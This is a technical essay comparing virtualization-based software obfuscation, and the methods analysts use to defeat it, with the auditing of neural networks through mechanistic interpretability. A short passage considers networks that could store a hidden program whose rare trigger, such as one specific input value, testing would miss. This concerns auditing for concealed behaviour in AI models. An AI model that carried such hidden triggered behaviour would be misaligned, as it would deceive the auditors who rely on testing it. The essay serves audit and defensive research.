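# Lessons from virtualization-based software obfuscation for auditing learned programs

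## How an interpreter hides a program, and what a learned program is

Virtualization-based obfuscation hides what a program does. A protection tool translates part of the program's machine code into instructions for an invented processor. It then replaces the original code with the translation and an interpreter, a piece of code that reads those instructions and carries them out. An analyst who opens the file finds the interpreter and a block of numbers that ordinary tools can't read. Commercial tools such as VMProtect and Code Virtualizer are sold to protect licence checks and registration keys. Malware authors use the same products to hide what their code does from security firms.

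Analysts have recovered the hidden programs in many such files, but each of their methods requires the target to have specific properties. Auditors of neural networks, who try to establish what a network will do before people rely on it, also start from a file of numbers. Some networks carry out procedures with identifiable steps, but those steps are not visible in the numbers. How many of the analysts' methods apply to networks depends on how closely the parts of an interpreter and its hidden program match those of a network and its learned program.

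### A program in fifteen numbers

The translated form of the hidden program is called bytecode. Each bytecode instruction starts with an opcode, a number that selects the operation, and most continue with operands, numbers that select what the operation applies to. The interpreter stores the position of the current instruction in a virtual program counter (VPC). Its dispatcher fetches the opcode at that position and passes control to the matching handler, the piece of interpreter code that carries out one kind of instruction. When the handler finishes, the VPC advances and the cycle repeats.

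*Towards Static Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Binaries* (Kinder, 2012) gives an example small enough to run by hand, written in a C-like notation instead of the machine code that real tools work on. The interpreter has four handlers. Opcode 03 adds one to a value. Opcode 52 copies one value over another. Opcode 08 is a conditional jump that moves the VPC ahead by a stored distance if a given value is zero or less. Opcode 18 calls a function outside the interpreter and passes it a value. Any other opcode stops the run. The bytecode is a list of fifteen numbers. It starts with `52, 01, 02, 03, 01, 03, 01` and continues with `08, 00, 03, 03, 01, 18, 01, 00`.

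A second list, `00, 00, 10, 05`, holds the values that the hidden program works on. Positions in both lists count from zero. In the list of values, slot 0 belongs to a variable x, which the caller supplies, slot 1 belongs to a variable y, and the other two slots hold the constants 10 and 5. Starting with the VPC at 0, the run goes like this:

| VPC | Numbers read | What the handler does | Source program |
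|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 01 02 | copies slot 2 (the constant 10) into slot 1 | y = 10 |
| 3 | 03 01 | adds 1 to slot 1 | y = y + 1 |
| 5 | 03 01 | adds 1 to slot 1 | y = y + 1 |
| 7 | 08 00 03 | if slot 0 is zero or less, adds slot 3 (the constant 5) to the VPC, giving 12; otherwise moves on to 10 | if x > 0: |
| 10 | 03 01 | adds 1 to slot 1 | y = y + 1 |
| 12 | 18 01 | calls the outside function with slot 1 | call(y) |
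| 14 | 00 | stops, since no handler matches | end |

That is a five-line program, counting the condition and the addition it guards as one line. It sets y to 10, adds 1, adds 1 again, adds 1 more if x is positive, and calls a function with y. The function receives 13 if x is positive and 12 otherwise.

The decoding was easy only because the interpreter was readable and the VPC's starting point was known. The number 03 occurs four times in the list. At positions 3, 5 and 10 it means "add one", and at position 9 it is an operand that points to the slot with the jump distance. An analyst can't distinguish these uses from the number alone. The choice of 52 to mean "copy" is also arbitrary. An obfuscation tool can shuffle the opcodes for every file it protects, and, as Kinder points out, it can also merge or split instructions, so recognising patterns in the bytecode helps an analyst very little.

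The interpreter's code is no more help on its own. Its control-flow graph, the map of its blocks and the jumps between them, is a loop with a few branches, and it would be the same if the lists held a different program. All three additions run through the same lines of code, and only the VPC distinguishes them, so Kinder built an analysis that keeps separate results for each VPC value. The interpreter could just as well be protecting a legitimate product, so a virus scanner that flags every interpreter it recognises will also flag harmless software.

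### Saved registers, and the size of real cases

A processor keeps the values it is working on in a small set of named storage places called registers, and records facts about the last result (whether it was zero, for instance) in single bits called flags. The rest of the program runs normally, so a hidden function has to leave the registers in the state that the surrounding code needs. In its analysis of a malicious loader called Wslink, the security company ESET (2022) explains that obfuscators generally virtualize only selected functions and overwrite the body of each with a call to an entry routine. This routine chooses the right bytecode, saves the registers, and starts the interpreter. The structure that receives the saved registers and flags is called the context, a term Rolles already used in 2009 in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators*. As the bytecode runs, it changes memory and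 this saved copy. At the exit, the interpreter loads the copy back into the real registers and returns to the ordinary code. A single function may leave and re-enter the interpreter several times, for example when it contains an instruction that the invented processor lacks.

The border is a good place for an analyst to examine values, because they have their ordinary meaning again there. The makers of obfuscators know this and try to hide it. According to *OASIF* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Code Virtualizer and a related product, Themida, insert decoy context switches, sometimes at the same stack depth as a real restoration, while VMProtect disguises the instructions that do the switching.

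Commercial instruction sets are also far larger than Kinder's. Wang and colleagues count 138 virtual instructions for Code Virtualizer and Themida and 237 for VMProtect. In the first two products, each native instruction has its own handler. VMProtect builds some operations, such as exclusive-or, from several handlers, so no single handler performs them. Even simple native instructions are split into several steps. Rolles gives the example of an Intel-type (x86) instruction that loads a value from a computed address. Its virtual version needs separate steps to fetch one register, multiply it by four, fetch a second register, add the two, add a constant, and read memory at the result.

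All this makes runs very long. Kim, Lee and Cho (2026), in *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, protected small test programs with VMProtect and recorded a trace of each, which lists every machine instruction executed in one run. Three original instructions became a trace of 5,466 lines, and twenty became 15,262. In their example program, which computes r = x + y, the sum passed through 83 handlers. Most lines in such a trace decode operands, determine where execution goes next, or are junk, and don't carry out the hidden program's own computation.

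### Central and threaded dispatch

Kinder's interpreter has one dispatcher, at the top of the loop, and every handler returns to it. This design is the simplest and the easiest to spot. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies the block with the most outgoing jumps as the dispatcher and labels its direct successors as handlers.

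Threaded dispatch removes the central dispatcher. Each handler instead ends with its own small dispatcher, which reads the next opcode, calculates the address of the next handler, and jumps there. In Kinder's example, the code for "add one" would end by looking up the next operation. *XuanJia* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern protectors gave up the central dispatcher because its pattern was so conspicuous. The paper describes a research obfuscator that uses threaded dispatch and has templates for 155 handlers. It puts only the handlers a file needs into the protected version, so that nobody can learn the full instruction set from one sample.

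Threading changes where dispatching happens but keeps the bytecode, the handlers and the VPC. It also does not always hide the central dispatcher. An and colleagues tested files from Tigress, an obfuscator common in academic work, and found that ordinary compiler optimization often merged the scattered dispatchers back into a central block.

*Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) lists four jobs an analyst has to do before reading the hidden program: find the interpreter, map its handlers, work out what each handler does, and write a disassembler, which turns the bytecode into readable instructions.

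### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a few simple nonlinear steps. Its weights, also called parameters, are the fixed multipliers and offsets in that calculation. Training sets them through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples. Its activations are the numbers it computes between the input and the output, and they change with every input. A layer is one stage of the calculation. It forms weighted sums of a list of activations and usually passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. A neuron is one of these sums together with its nonlinear step.

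Two neurons are enough for Kinder's program. For any whole number x,

y = 12 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

comes to 13 if x is positive and 12 if it is not. The weights here are the two multipliers of x (both 1), the offsets 0 and −1, the factors +1 and −1 on the two neurons, and the 12 at the front. The activations for x = 5 are 5 and 4. This network gives the right answer for every input, and yet it contains no "add one" and no trace of the constant 10, and it never tests a condition and jumps. An auditor who recovered the formula would know everything about the program's behaviour and could not tell that someone had once written it in five lines.

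Large language models are built on a more elaborate design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of that token's residual stream. The stream then passes through a series of blocks. As the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explains, each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", the plain kind of layer in the two-neuron example). Both layers take their input from the stream and add their output back to it:

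stream ← stream + attention(stream)

stream ← stream + MLP(stream)

The MLP layer works on one token's stream at a time, while attention moves information between tokens. For each token, attention scores the tokens that token may draw on, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up information from those tokens in these proportions. The lecture notes *Transformers* call this a "learned, content-dependent weighted average". The weights that produce the scores are fixed after training, but the proportions depend on the text, so the same attention layer can take information from different places on different inputs. Each attention layer has several heads that do this in parallel. After the last block, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

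Opcode 52 overwrites a slot in Kinder's list of values, which erases the old content. A transformer's layers, however, can only add to the residual stream, so a layer has to add the negative of something to remove it. Otherwise, what earlier layers wrote stays mixed into the same vector.

### Olah's analogy

The comparison between networks and compiled programs has a history of its own. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it back to a 2015 essay by Chris Olah and to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which defined mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, by its likeness to a programmer's work on an unfamiliar binary. (A binary is a program in the form of machine code.) The fullest statement came in June 2022, when Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the two fields side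 by side:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| The binary | The parameters, or weights |
| The processor, virtual machine or interpreter that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations in each layer |
| A variable, at its place in memory | A single neuron or a feature direction |

In the last row, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a picture shows a car. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is hard to find. A feature direction is a combination of activations that represents the feature, and it may or may not correspond to a single neuron.

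Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a program. Networks and operating systems both have far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand them by going through each one. Reverse engineers can still understand an operating system because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, if someone can read them. But just as a reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, they can't interpret a weight, which sets how strongly one activation affects another, without knowing what both activations mean. Olah therefore concludes that finding the variables is arguably the central task.

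The third row of the table needs some care, because if the architecture is the interpreter, every network counts as virtualized bytecode. But anyone who can run the network has the code for its layers and knows exactly what each operation does, whereas an obfuscator's strength, as ESET explains, lies in an instruction set that the analyst does not know. In this respect, a network is like ordinary compiled code on a well-documented processor. A closer match to virtualization would need a second interpreter inside the network, made of weights.

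### Three places for a learned program

Suppose a network gives the same answers as Kinder's program, 12 or 13. It could produce them in three different ways, and an auditor would want something different in each case.

A network could compute the answer directly, as the two-neuron formula does. The program is then a fixed procedure spread through the weights. Induction heads, which let a language model continue the text ABABA with B, are a well-known example. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the mechanism as some attention heads that look for an earlier A, combined with others that attend to the token after it. They note that this is only one component of a complete account, which would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction. An auditor wants a readable statement of the algorithm and of the inputs on which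 it operates. Devirtualization, the recovery of a hidden program in a form that no longer needs its interpreter, does not apply because there is no instruction list to extract. The auditor instead has to reverse engineer the network as one would compiled code.

Alternatively, the weights could store the fifteen numbers as data, with other weights forming an interpreter that reads them. Researchers have built transformers by hand with interpreters in their weights. An auditor of such a model would have nearly the same problem as a malware analyst, and would want to find which weights hold the list, work out how they encode the instructions, and then recover the whole program, including branches that no test has triggered. If the jump in Kinder's example happened only when x equaled one particular nine-digit number, testing would almost certainly miss it, but the decoded list would show it.

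Finally, a user could type the program into the prompt, with the network's weights supplying only the interpreter. The embedding turns the fifteen numbers into activations, and later layers act on them. The auditor can then read the program, but the interpreter is obscure, which is the reverse of protected software. The auditor has to find out which pieces of text the network treats as instructions, what it does with each one, and whether it follows the program as written. Inspecting the weights alone cannot clear such a system, because the same interpreter runs both harmless and harmful programs. Virus scanners flag innocent software for the same reason.

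Only the stored program and the program in the prompt match virtualization closely, because only they keep a list of instructions separate from the machinery that executes it. Without that separation, terms like VPC, dispatcher and handler have nothing to refer to. Because all weights are numbers in a file, a fixed procedure can be hard to distinguish from stored data, but substitution is a reasonable test. If replacing one group of weights produces a different, predictable program while the remaining weights perform the same operations as before, the replaced group was acting as data. In the two-neuron network, changing the 12 to 20 shifts every answer by eight, but no choice of the network's few numbers would make it run an arbitrary program in Kinder's instruction set.

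### Where the analogy is weakest

The main disagreement with all this comes from *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Nanda's notes of a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. They found that much of the mindset carries over between the two fields. Both distinguish static analysis, which examines the code or the weights without running them, from dynamic analysis, which watches a run. In both, an expert tries to find the part that matters and leaves the rest alone. Nanda was surprised to hear that reverse engineers rarely aim to turn a whole binary back into source code.

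But the notes also record a "big disanalogy" between software and networks. Software represents its inputs in standard ways that a reverse engineer can rely on, while in a network, finding the representations is most of the work. Yona gives two examples of how these standards help. A program that opens compressed images will do a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare elsewhere, so a block full of it that the image-loading code calls is very probably the decompressor. To find the serial-number check in Photoshop, an analyst can set a breakpoint (a marker that halts the program) on every call to the Windows function that opens a message box, type in a wrong number, and see which call halts the program. In both cases the analyst knows beforehand how the machine represents an image or a message box.

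This is a serious objection to treating a network as an ordinary binary, and it is consistent with Olah's view that finding the variables is the central task. It has less force against the comparison with virtualized code, where the obfuscator has deliberately scrambled the program's representation. Even there, the standard parts survive where the program connects to ordinary code. Kinder's bytecode has to pass a real value to a real function, and a commercial interpreter has to restore real registers when it exits. A network's input and output tokens are similarly readable, as plain text. Olah notes that in some cases, such as transformers with attention layers and no MLP layers, researchers can describe all of the operations in terms of inputs and outputs, without having to interpret the variables in between, but they can't do this for most networks. The variables in virtualized code are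 also easier to track. Once an analyst has worked out that slot 1 is y, it stays y for the whole run, in one place and with nothing else in it. In networks, according to Olah's essay, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a feature may be spread across many neurons.

Ordinary training reduces errors on examples, and any obscurity in the resulting network is a by-product. A trained network therefore has no decoy context switches or junk added to waste an analyst's time, and no vendor updates it in response to the latest analysis tool. Sudhir and colleagues, by contrast, have to assume that an obfuscator's makers know exactly how the analysis method works.

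Because a learned program has no author, an auditor also loses a source of clues. Yona advises reverse engineers to think like the programmer and ask which of the possible ways of writing a function a person would have chosen. With protected software, they can apply this to both the person who wrote the program and the person who designed the instruction set. That designer also drew up a finite list of instructions, 237 in VMProtect's case. An auditor of a trained network would first have to establish that it has an instruction set at all.

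## VMProtect in 2009: rebuilding the hidden instruction set

Automatic unpackers in 2009 let a protected program run until it had decrypted its own code in memory, then copied that code to disk. This failed on VMProtect, which permanently discards the original machine code when it protects a file. Rolles therefore treated the problem as one of compilation. The bytecode is a program in some language, and the interpreter, however unreadable, fully defines that language. An analyst who has worked out the definition can write a compiler that translates the bytecode back into ordinary x86 code. Virus signatures and standard analysis tools then work on that code.

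### Template languages

VMProtect chooses the language at random for each file, so a compiler for one sample would fail on the next. But Rolles observed that every obfuscator contains one or a few template languages and derives each protected file's language from one of them. Themida offered its users four templates, called RISC-64, RISC-128, CISC and CISC-2.

Two files from the same template share their operations and differ mostly in how their opcodes are numbered. They may also disguise constants differently and carry different junk in their handlers. In Kinder's small interpreter, giving "copy" the number 08 and the conditional jump the number 52 would produce a new language in this sense, but anyone who knew the old one could learn it in a minute.

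Analysts therefore have to do the laborious work of understanding what the virtual processor can do only once per product. A program can then work out how each new file differs from the template. The amount of variation depended on the edition of VMProtect. In files from the free demonstration version, the handlers had identical machine code, and only their order in the dispatch table and the order of saved registers changed. The registered version, which Rolles studied in malware samples from an antivirus partnership, also varied the handlers' code and the decoding of constants, and some samples read their bytecode backwards.

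### Studying the interpreter

VMProtect's virtual processor is a stack machine. Its instructions remove (pop) their inputs from the top of a stack, a list in which the last value added is the first one removed, and add (push) their results to it. The saved registers and flags start on this stack, and the first bytecode instructions pop them into a scratch area of sixteen slots, which serve as the virtual registers. The x86 instruction that adds register bx to register ax becomes five steps: fetch bx, fetch ax, add them, store the flags in a slot, and store the sum in the slot for ax.

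The instruction set is also missing a good deal. It has no subtraction, no conditional jump, and none of the logical operations "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". VMProtect builds the logical ones from a single operation, NOR, which inverts every bit of its two inputs and then keeps the bits that are 1 in both. NOR of a value with itself simply inverts it, so

a and b = NOR(NOR(a, a), NOR(b, b)).

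Once an analyst knows this identity, a compiler can apply it in reverse wherever the pattern appears.

The second step is to find where the program enters the interpreter, which Rolles leaves to the analyst. A jump into the interpreter looks like any other jump, so it is hard to detect without running the file. In practice, the part of a program worth protecting, such as an encryption routine, is usually obvious.

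### Matching handlers through the junk

The next step is to say which handler in a new file performs which operation. In the registered version, no two files had the same handler code, but VMProtect produced the variety in just one way. It inserted harmless instructions between the real ones and left the real ones exactly as they were. The handler that reads a value from memory, for example, looks like this:

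```
mov eax, [ebp+0]     ; take an address from the top of the stack
    ...junk...
mov eax, fs:[eax]    ; read the memory at that address
    ...junk...
mov [ebp+0], eax     ; put the value where the address was
```

A regular expression is a text pattern that can include gaps, which match any text. A pattern made of the three real instructions with gaps between them matches the clean handler and every padded copy of it. A short handler's pattern can also match part of a longer handler, so Rolles compares each unknown handler with all the clean ones and takes the largest match.

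This trick is simple, but it works only if the real instructions survive as text. An obfuscator could defeat it by replacing "not eax" with an exclusive-or against all ones, which gives the same result. Rolles knew this and suggested comparing what handlers compute instead of how they are written, which later work did with symbolic execution. In 2021 the reverse-engineering blog Back Engineering still used pattern matching on VMProtect 2, but its tool decodes each instruction first and compares the operands, because one x86 instruction can have several encodings. A single load from memory, for example, can appear as three different byte sequences.

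Handlers that take a constant from the bytecode need more work, because VMProtect stores the constant in disguise and the handler undoes the disguise with arithmetic that varies from file to file. One handler in the 2009 paper pops a value into a scratch slot whose number it reads from the bytecode. Six instructions turn the stored byte into the real slot number. If the stored byte is 180, they act as follows (39h is 57 in decimal, and bytes wrap around at 256):

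```
neg al         ; 180 -> 76     negate
ror al, 2      ;  76 -> 19     rotate the bits two places right
xor al, 39h    ;  19 -> 42     exclusive-or with 57
dec al         ;  42 -> 41     subtract one
neg al         ;  41 -> 215    negate
not al         ; 215 -> 40     invert every bit
```

Rolles extracts these six instructions from the handler by slicing, which keeps only the instructions that affect a chosen value. Here, the slice consists of the instructions that modify the register al. It is a working decoder that the analyst's tool can copy unchanged, so nobody has to understand the arithmetic.

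Once the handlers are named and the decoders cut out, a plugin of about 5,000 lines writes the source code of a new disassembler for each protected file. *Part 1* (RolfRolles, 2008), a blog post from the year before, shows the beginning of one, which is little more than a long list of cases. Opcode 0 means "pop into slot 0", opcode 4 means "pop into slot 4", and both lead to the same handler. Opcode 3 takes its slot number from the following byte, so the next instruction begins two bytes further on.

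### From sixteen lines to one

Disassembled VMProtect bytecode is still hard to read, since a value may go onto the stack dozens of instructions before anything uses it. Rolles translates it into an intermediate language, a simpler notation in which every push, pop and assignment is explicit. The translation introduces temporary variables, written t3, t4 and so on. His running example adjusts esp, the register that holds the address of the top of the stack. It has fourteen stack operations and two additions:

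| Line | Intermediate code | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | push −88 | −88 |
| 2 | push esp | esp, −88 |
| 3 | push 4 | 4, esp, −88 |
| 4 | pop t3 | esp, −88 |
| 5 | pop t4 | −88 |
| 6 | t5 = t3 + t4 | −88 |
| 7 | push t5 | t5, −88 |
| 8 | push flags of t5 | flags of t5, t5, −88 |
| 9 | pop slot 52 | t5, −88 |
| 10 | pop t6 | −88 |
| 11 | pop t7 | empty |
| 12 | t8 = t6 + t7 | empty |
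| 13 | push t8 | t8 |
| 14 | push flags of t8 | flags of t8, t8 |
| 15 | pop slot 12 | t8 |
| 16 | pop esp | empty |

From here on the tools are the ones that ordinary compilers use to tidy up code. The first pass removes the stack. It reads the lines in order, remembers what each push put on the stack, and replaces the matching pop with a direct assignment. Line 4 pops what line 3 pushed, so it becomes t3 = 4. Nine lines remain:

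```
t3 = 4
t4 = esp
t5 = t3 + t4
slot 52 = flags of t5
t6 = t5
t7 = -88
t8 = t6 + t7
slot 12 = flags of t8
esp = t8
```

Constant propagation then replaces a variable with the constant it holds, and copy propagation replaces a variable that duplicates another. Here t3 becomes 4, t4 becomes esp, and t6 becomes t5. The temporaries all disappear, leaving one line that sets esp to esp + 4 − 88 and two that store flags in the scratch area. The 80% cut in intermediate code that Rolles reports is for this fragment. Finally, the same passes run over the scratch slots, along with dead-store elimination, which deletes writes whose values are never read. In the paper, this leaves the single statement esp = esp − 84.

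That number is wrong by four. The original program subtracted 88, as the paper's listing of the unprotected code shows, and the 2008 version of the example in *Part 3* (RolfRolles, 2008) correctly ends with −88. The handler for "push esp" in line 2 copies the stack pointer after line 1 has lowered it by four bytes, and the 4 in line 3 cancels that shift. An optimizer that takes "esp" in line 2 for its value at the start of the fragment misses this shift but still applies the correction. Every optimization is sound, but the output is a slightly different program because the translation into intermediate code left out a side effect.

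The method works well on a whole block. After the compiler has also turned the NOR constructions back into ordinary logic, Rolles gets fifteen lines, compared with fourteen in the original. The extra line records flags that the original instruction sets implicitly, and apart from the stack adjustment, the two listings match instruction for instruction. Generating x86 code from there requires choosing the right registers, which the optimizations have already identified. However, Rolles does not say how many files he recovered, and he checks correctness by comparing the two listings side by side.

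### Rotalumé: finding the bytecode from a trace

Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues tried to remove the need for an expert in *Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators* (2009). Their system, Rotalumé, starts with no knowledge of the product. It runs the malware in a protected environment, records a trace, and analyzes the trace using data-flow and taint analysis. Data-flow analysis tracks where each value came from and where it went. Taint analysis is a form of data-flow analysis in which the analyst labels certain data and the label spreads to everything computed from them.

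Kinder's fifteen numbers show why this can reveal an instruction set. Suppose an analysis labels each number the interpreter reads. The first, 52, determines which handler runs, while the 01 and 02 after it determine only which slots that handler touches. The next number that selects a handler is the 03 at position 3. The first instruction is therefore three numbers long, with one opcode and two operands, and we can work this out without knowing what 52 means. The labels also show where the bytecode is stored, because it is the region of memory whose contents repeatedly determine the next handler.

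Rotalumé uses the buffers, boundaries and meanings it recovers to build control-flow graphs for later analysis. Sharif and colleagues tested it on legitimate programs and malware obfuscated with VMProtect and Code Virtualizer. They report that it accurately revealed the syntax and meaning of the instruction sets and reconstructed execution paths of the original programs.

An execution trace records only the instructions that ran. If x is 0, Kinder's interpreter jumps from position 7 to position 12 and never reads the addition at position 10, so a trace of that run omits it. A disassembler like the one Rolles generates can decode the addition whether or not it ever executes. Rolles cites Rotalumé as a partial replacement for his first steps that would still leave an analyst with work to do before fully breaking the protection.

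Obfuscator makers also reacted. By 2022, methods that looked for a central dispatch loop in the trace, including Rotalumé, failed on threaded interpreters and on files with fake loops added as decoys, according to *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2022). That paper proposes a different way to replace the expert.

### Feeding the obfuscator chosen instructions

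Li and colleagues reviewed 13,512 malware analysis reports from three years and found that nearly 99% of the virtualized samples used a commercial obfuscator. An analyst can buy the same product, use it to protect a program whose code they know, and see what each instruction turns into. The idea comes from the chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where an attacker learns about a cipher by choosing messages for it to encrypt.

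In practice, it is hard to find one translated instruction in a huge trace. The solution uses instructions that the invented processor lacks, which Li and colleagues call anchors. The program has to leave the interpreter to run an anchor and then re-enter it, so the anchor appears unchanged in the trace, with the real registers restored just before it and saved again just after. They tried 1,584 forms of x86 instructions and found 760 that work as anchors in all four products they tested: VMProtect, Code Virtualizer, Themida and Obsidium.

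To learn how a product translates "xor ebx, 0xdead", the researchers write a small program with that instruction between two anchors, protect it, run it, and keep only the part of the execution trace between the anchors. They then slice backwards from ebx, which should hold the result, to find every instruction that contributed to it. A rewriting step replaces the interpreter's internal storage with ordinary registers, and a second slice, forwards from the inputs, removes the code that only chose handlers. They convert the remaining code into a formula, and a solver checks whether it equals the original instruction for every possible input. This check was missing when Rolles's 88 turned into 84.

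Li and colleagues' averages for a single instruction show how much of the work each stage does. "Tiger" and "shark" are two of the six virtual machines that Code Virtualizer and Themida share. These six succeeded the four templates of 2009.

| Product | Whole trace | Between anchors | After simplification | Translations learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMProtect 3.5 | 5,758 | 2,116 | 28 | 240 of 241 |
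| VMProtect 2.13.8 | 18,330 | 4,405 | 26 | 231 of 232 |
| Code Virtualizer / Themida 3.0.7, tiger | 42,828 | 9,131 | 16 | 138 of 138 |
| Code Virtualizer / Themida 3.0.7, shark | 3,696,909 | 3,673,495 | 532 | 138 of 138 |
| Obsidium 1.6.7 | 13,905 | 6,234 | 19 | 64 of 64 |

The one instruction that failed reverses the order of the bytes in a register, which their tool could not follow bit by bit. In total they extracted 1,915 verified translation rules, but these are less varied than the number suggests, because the same 138 instructions count ten times, once for each of five settings in two versions of Code Virtualizer and Themida. Wang and colleagues give 138 and 237 as the sizes of the virtual instruction sets. These figures match the numbers of native instructions in Li's test collection, so they are better read as counts of translated instructions than of handlers.

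The rules are quite orderly. In Code Virtualizer and Themida, the handler for an operation still contains the original x86 operation, and the stronger settings of the tiger machine only add more junk around it. VMProtect is harder to analyze. It can spread 116 of the tested instructions over several handlers, and it has a limited number of alternative recipes for the same instruction. In one recipe, exclusive-or with a constant takes two handlers that decrypt constants and four runs of one logical handler. (Li's diagram labels the logical handler NAND, but the recipe gives the right answer only if it is the NOR that Rolles describes.) VMProtect also encrypts its constants with a key that changes after every use, and the same key decrypts the bytecode. An analysis that follows the data behind "add 1 to ax" therefore also follows the key, which brings in thirteen handlers unrelated to the addition.

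Li and colleagues then used their rules to check the output of existing tools. VMHunt, a deobfuscator from 2018, locates the hidden program in a trace by finding where the interpreter saves and restores registers. On tiger it recovered only 14 of 138 instructions because of decoy register restorations, and on VMProtect it could not locate the protected section at all. When Li and colleagues used the anchors to direct VMHunt's search, it recovered all 138 instructions on tiger and all 237 on VMProtect. An older tool, generic-deobfuscator, recovered 52 of the 237 with or without the anchors. Its simplification rules had turned some real additions into constants, which cut the data flow the tool was tracking.

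The VMHunt result attributes nearly all of the failure to locating the code. It does not show that VMHunt with anchors can deobfuscate malware, because analysts can place anchors only in programs they write themselves, and Li and colleagues leave simplifying real malware to future work. Their rules also exclude jumps and other control transfers, whose translations they did not consider reusable. The rules are therefore a dictionary for straight-line code, and would not by themselves give the hidden program's control-flow graph. Wang and colleagues have since turned this dictionary into a test for language models, which score by naming the x86 instruction behind a handler or, for VMProtect, behind a combination of handlers.

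### What the target has to provide

All these methods need discrete handlers whose beginning and end an analyst can find, but not all of them need a central dispatcher. The threaded form of VMProtect 3.5 has no dispatcher, and Kim and colleagues still isolated its handlers. They looked for instructions that write a result into the virtual registers or stack, and traced back from each one to the most recent computed jump. The formulas they extracted this way matched the original program in 1,048 of 1,051 tests with twenty instructions each. If the interpreter interleaved two operations so that no stretch of code belonged to just one of them, an analyst would have no separate handler to match a pattern against.

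The interpreter also has to reuse its handlers. Identifying the addition handler is useful only because the same handler, or a recognisable copy, runs every time the hidden program adds. Threading relaxes this requirement somewhat. Li and colleagues test for a central dispatcher by protecting several identical additions and checking whether one handler serves them all, which implies that a threaded interpreter may keep several copies. Their method tolerates copies as long as the translation rule recurs. If an obfuscator generated a new rule for every occurrence, the analyst could not use one decoded rule to read any other part of the program.

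The third requirement is a family of languages that somebody can learn once. Commercial products have long met it. Li and colleagues found that the latest versions of VMProtect, Code Virtualizer and Themida reuse translation rules from older ones. It is less clear how much the products vary everything else, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in *Inspecting Virtual Machine Diversification Inside Virtualization Obfuscation* that nobody had studied this systematically before them. A private interpreter falls outside any known family. The only malware Li and colleagues knew of with its own virtual machine was the spyware FinFisher. Its virtual machine had just 34 handlers and a plain dispatch loop, so analysts could learn it from scratch. FinFisher's makers later switched to VMProtect.

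Each method also has a requirement of its own. Text matching requires the real instructions to remain unaltered among the junk. Rotalumé requires a run that reaches the code being analyzed. Li's method requires a copy of the obfuscator, or at least a way to submit programs to it and get the protected versions back.

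## Wslink and the Tigress test programs: symbolic execution

Rolles had suggested comparing what handlers compute instead of how they are written. Symbolic execution makes this possible by running code on named unknowns, so that at the end each register holds a formula in place of a number. The six instructions that decode an operand in Rolles's VMProtect handler are short enough to run this way by hand. If b is the stored byte, and ror(z, 2) means z with its bits rotated two places to the right, the register al goes through these values:

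```
neg al         ; -b
ror al, 2      ; ror(-b, 2)
xor al, 39h    ; ror(-b, 2) xor 57
dec al         ; (ror(-b, 2) xor 57) - 1
neg al         ; 1 - (ror(-b, 2) xor 57)
not al         ; (ror(-b, 2) xor 57) - 2
```

Inverting every bit of a number z gives −z − 1, so the last three instructions together subtract 2. Setting b to 180 gives 40, the same slot number as before. If another file decodes its operands with different instructions, an analyst can ask a solver for a b on which the two formulas give different results. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold and, if they can, finds values that satisfy them. If no such b exists, the two pieces of code do the same thing.

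For straight-line code, the engine produces one formula per register. At a conditional jump that depends on an unknown, it has to follow both outcomes. For each path, it records a path condition, which lists the requirements an input must meet to take that path. Kinder's hidden program has two paths, with the conditions x > 0 and x ≤ 0. For longer conditions, the solver finds an input that meets them. Given x > 0 and 3x + 1 = 22, it returns x = 7, and the analyst can run the program on 7 to watch that path.

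The number of paths can double at every such jump. Thirty independent yes-or-no tests in a row fit on a page of source code and allow 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. If the input determines how many times a loop repeats, the number of paths has no upper limit. This growth is called path explosion, and it is a particular danger with interpreters. If the engine loses track of the VPC, it can no longer determine the next opcode, and every handler becomes a possible next step.

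### One interpreter inside another

Wslink, the malicious loader that ESET analyzed, runs as a server on the infected machine. Hrčka (2022), in *Under the hood of Wslink’s multilayered virtual machine*, found two interpreters in it, one running on top of the other. The outer interpreter has 45 instructions. Each of their handlers saves the registers again and starts the inner interpreter, which has its own bytecode and 1,071 instructions. If a symbolic execution engine lost track of the inner interpreter's virtual program counter (VPC) for three steps, it would have to consider up to 1,071³, or about 1.2 billion, sequences of handlers.

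Both interpreters are also full of junk instructions, often pairs that cancel each other. The decompilers in IDA and Ghidra, two standard analysis programs, couldn't remove them. The symbolic engine in Miasm, a free reverse-engineering toolkit, could remove them because pairs that cancel drop out of the formulas it builds.

Hrčka started with the inner interpreter, whose first instruction was, unusually, not obfuscated. That instruction zeroed a virtual register, added 4 to another stored value, and used the number at the new position to look up the next handler in a table. From this he could tell where the interpreter keeps its VPC and handler table, and that it uses threaded dispatch.

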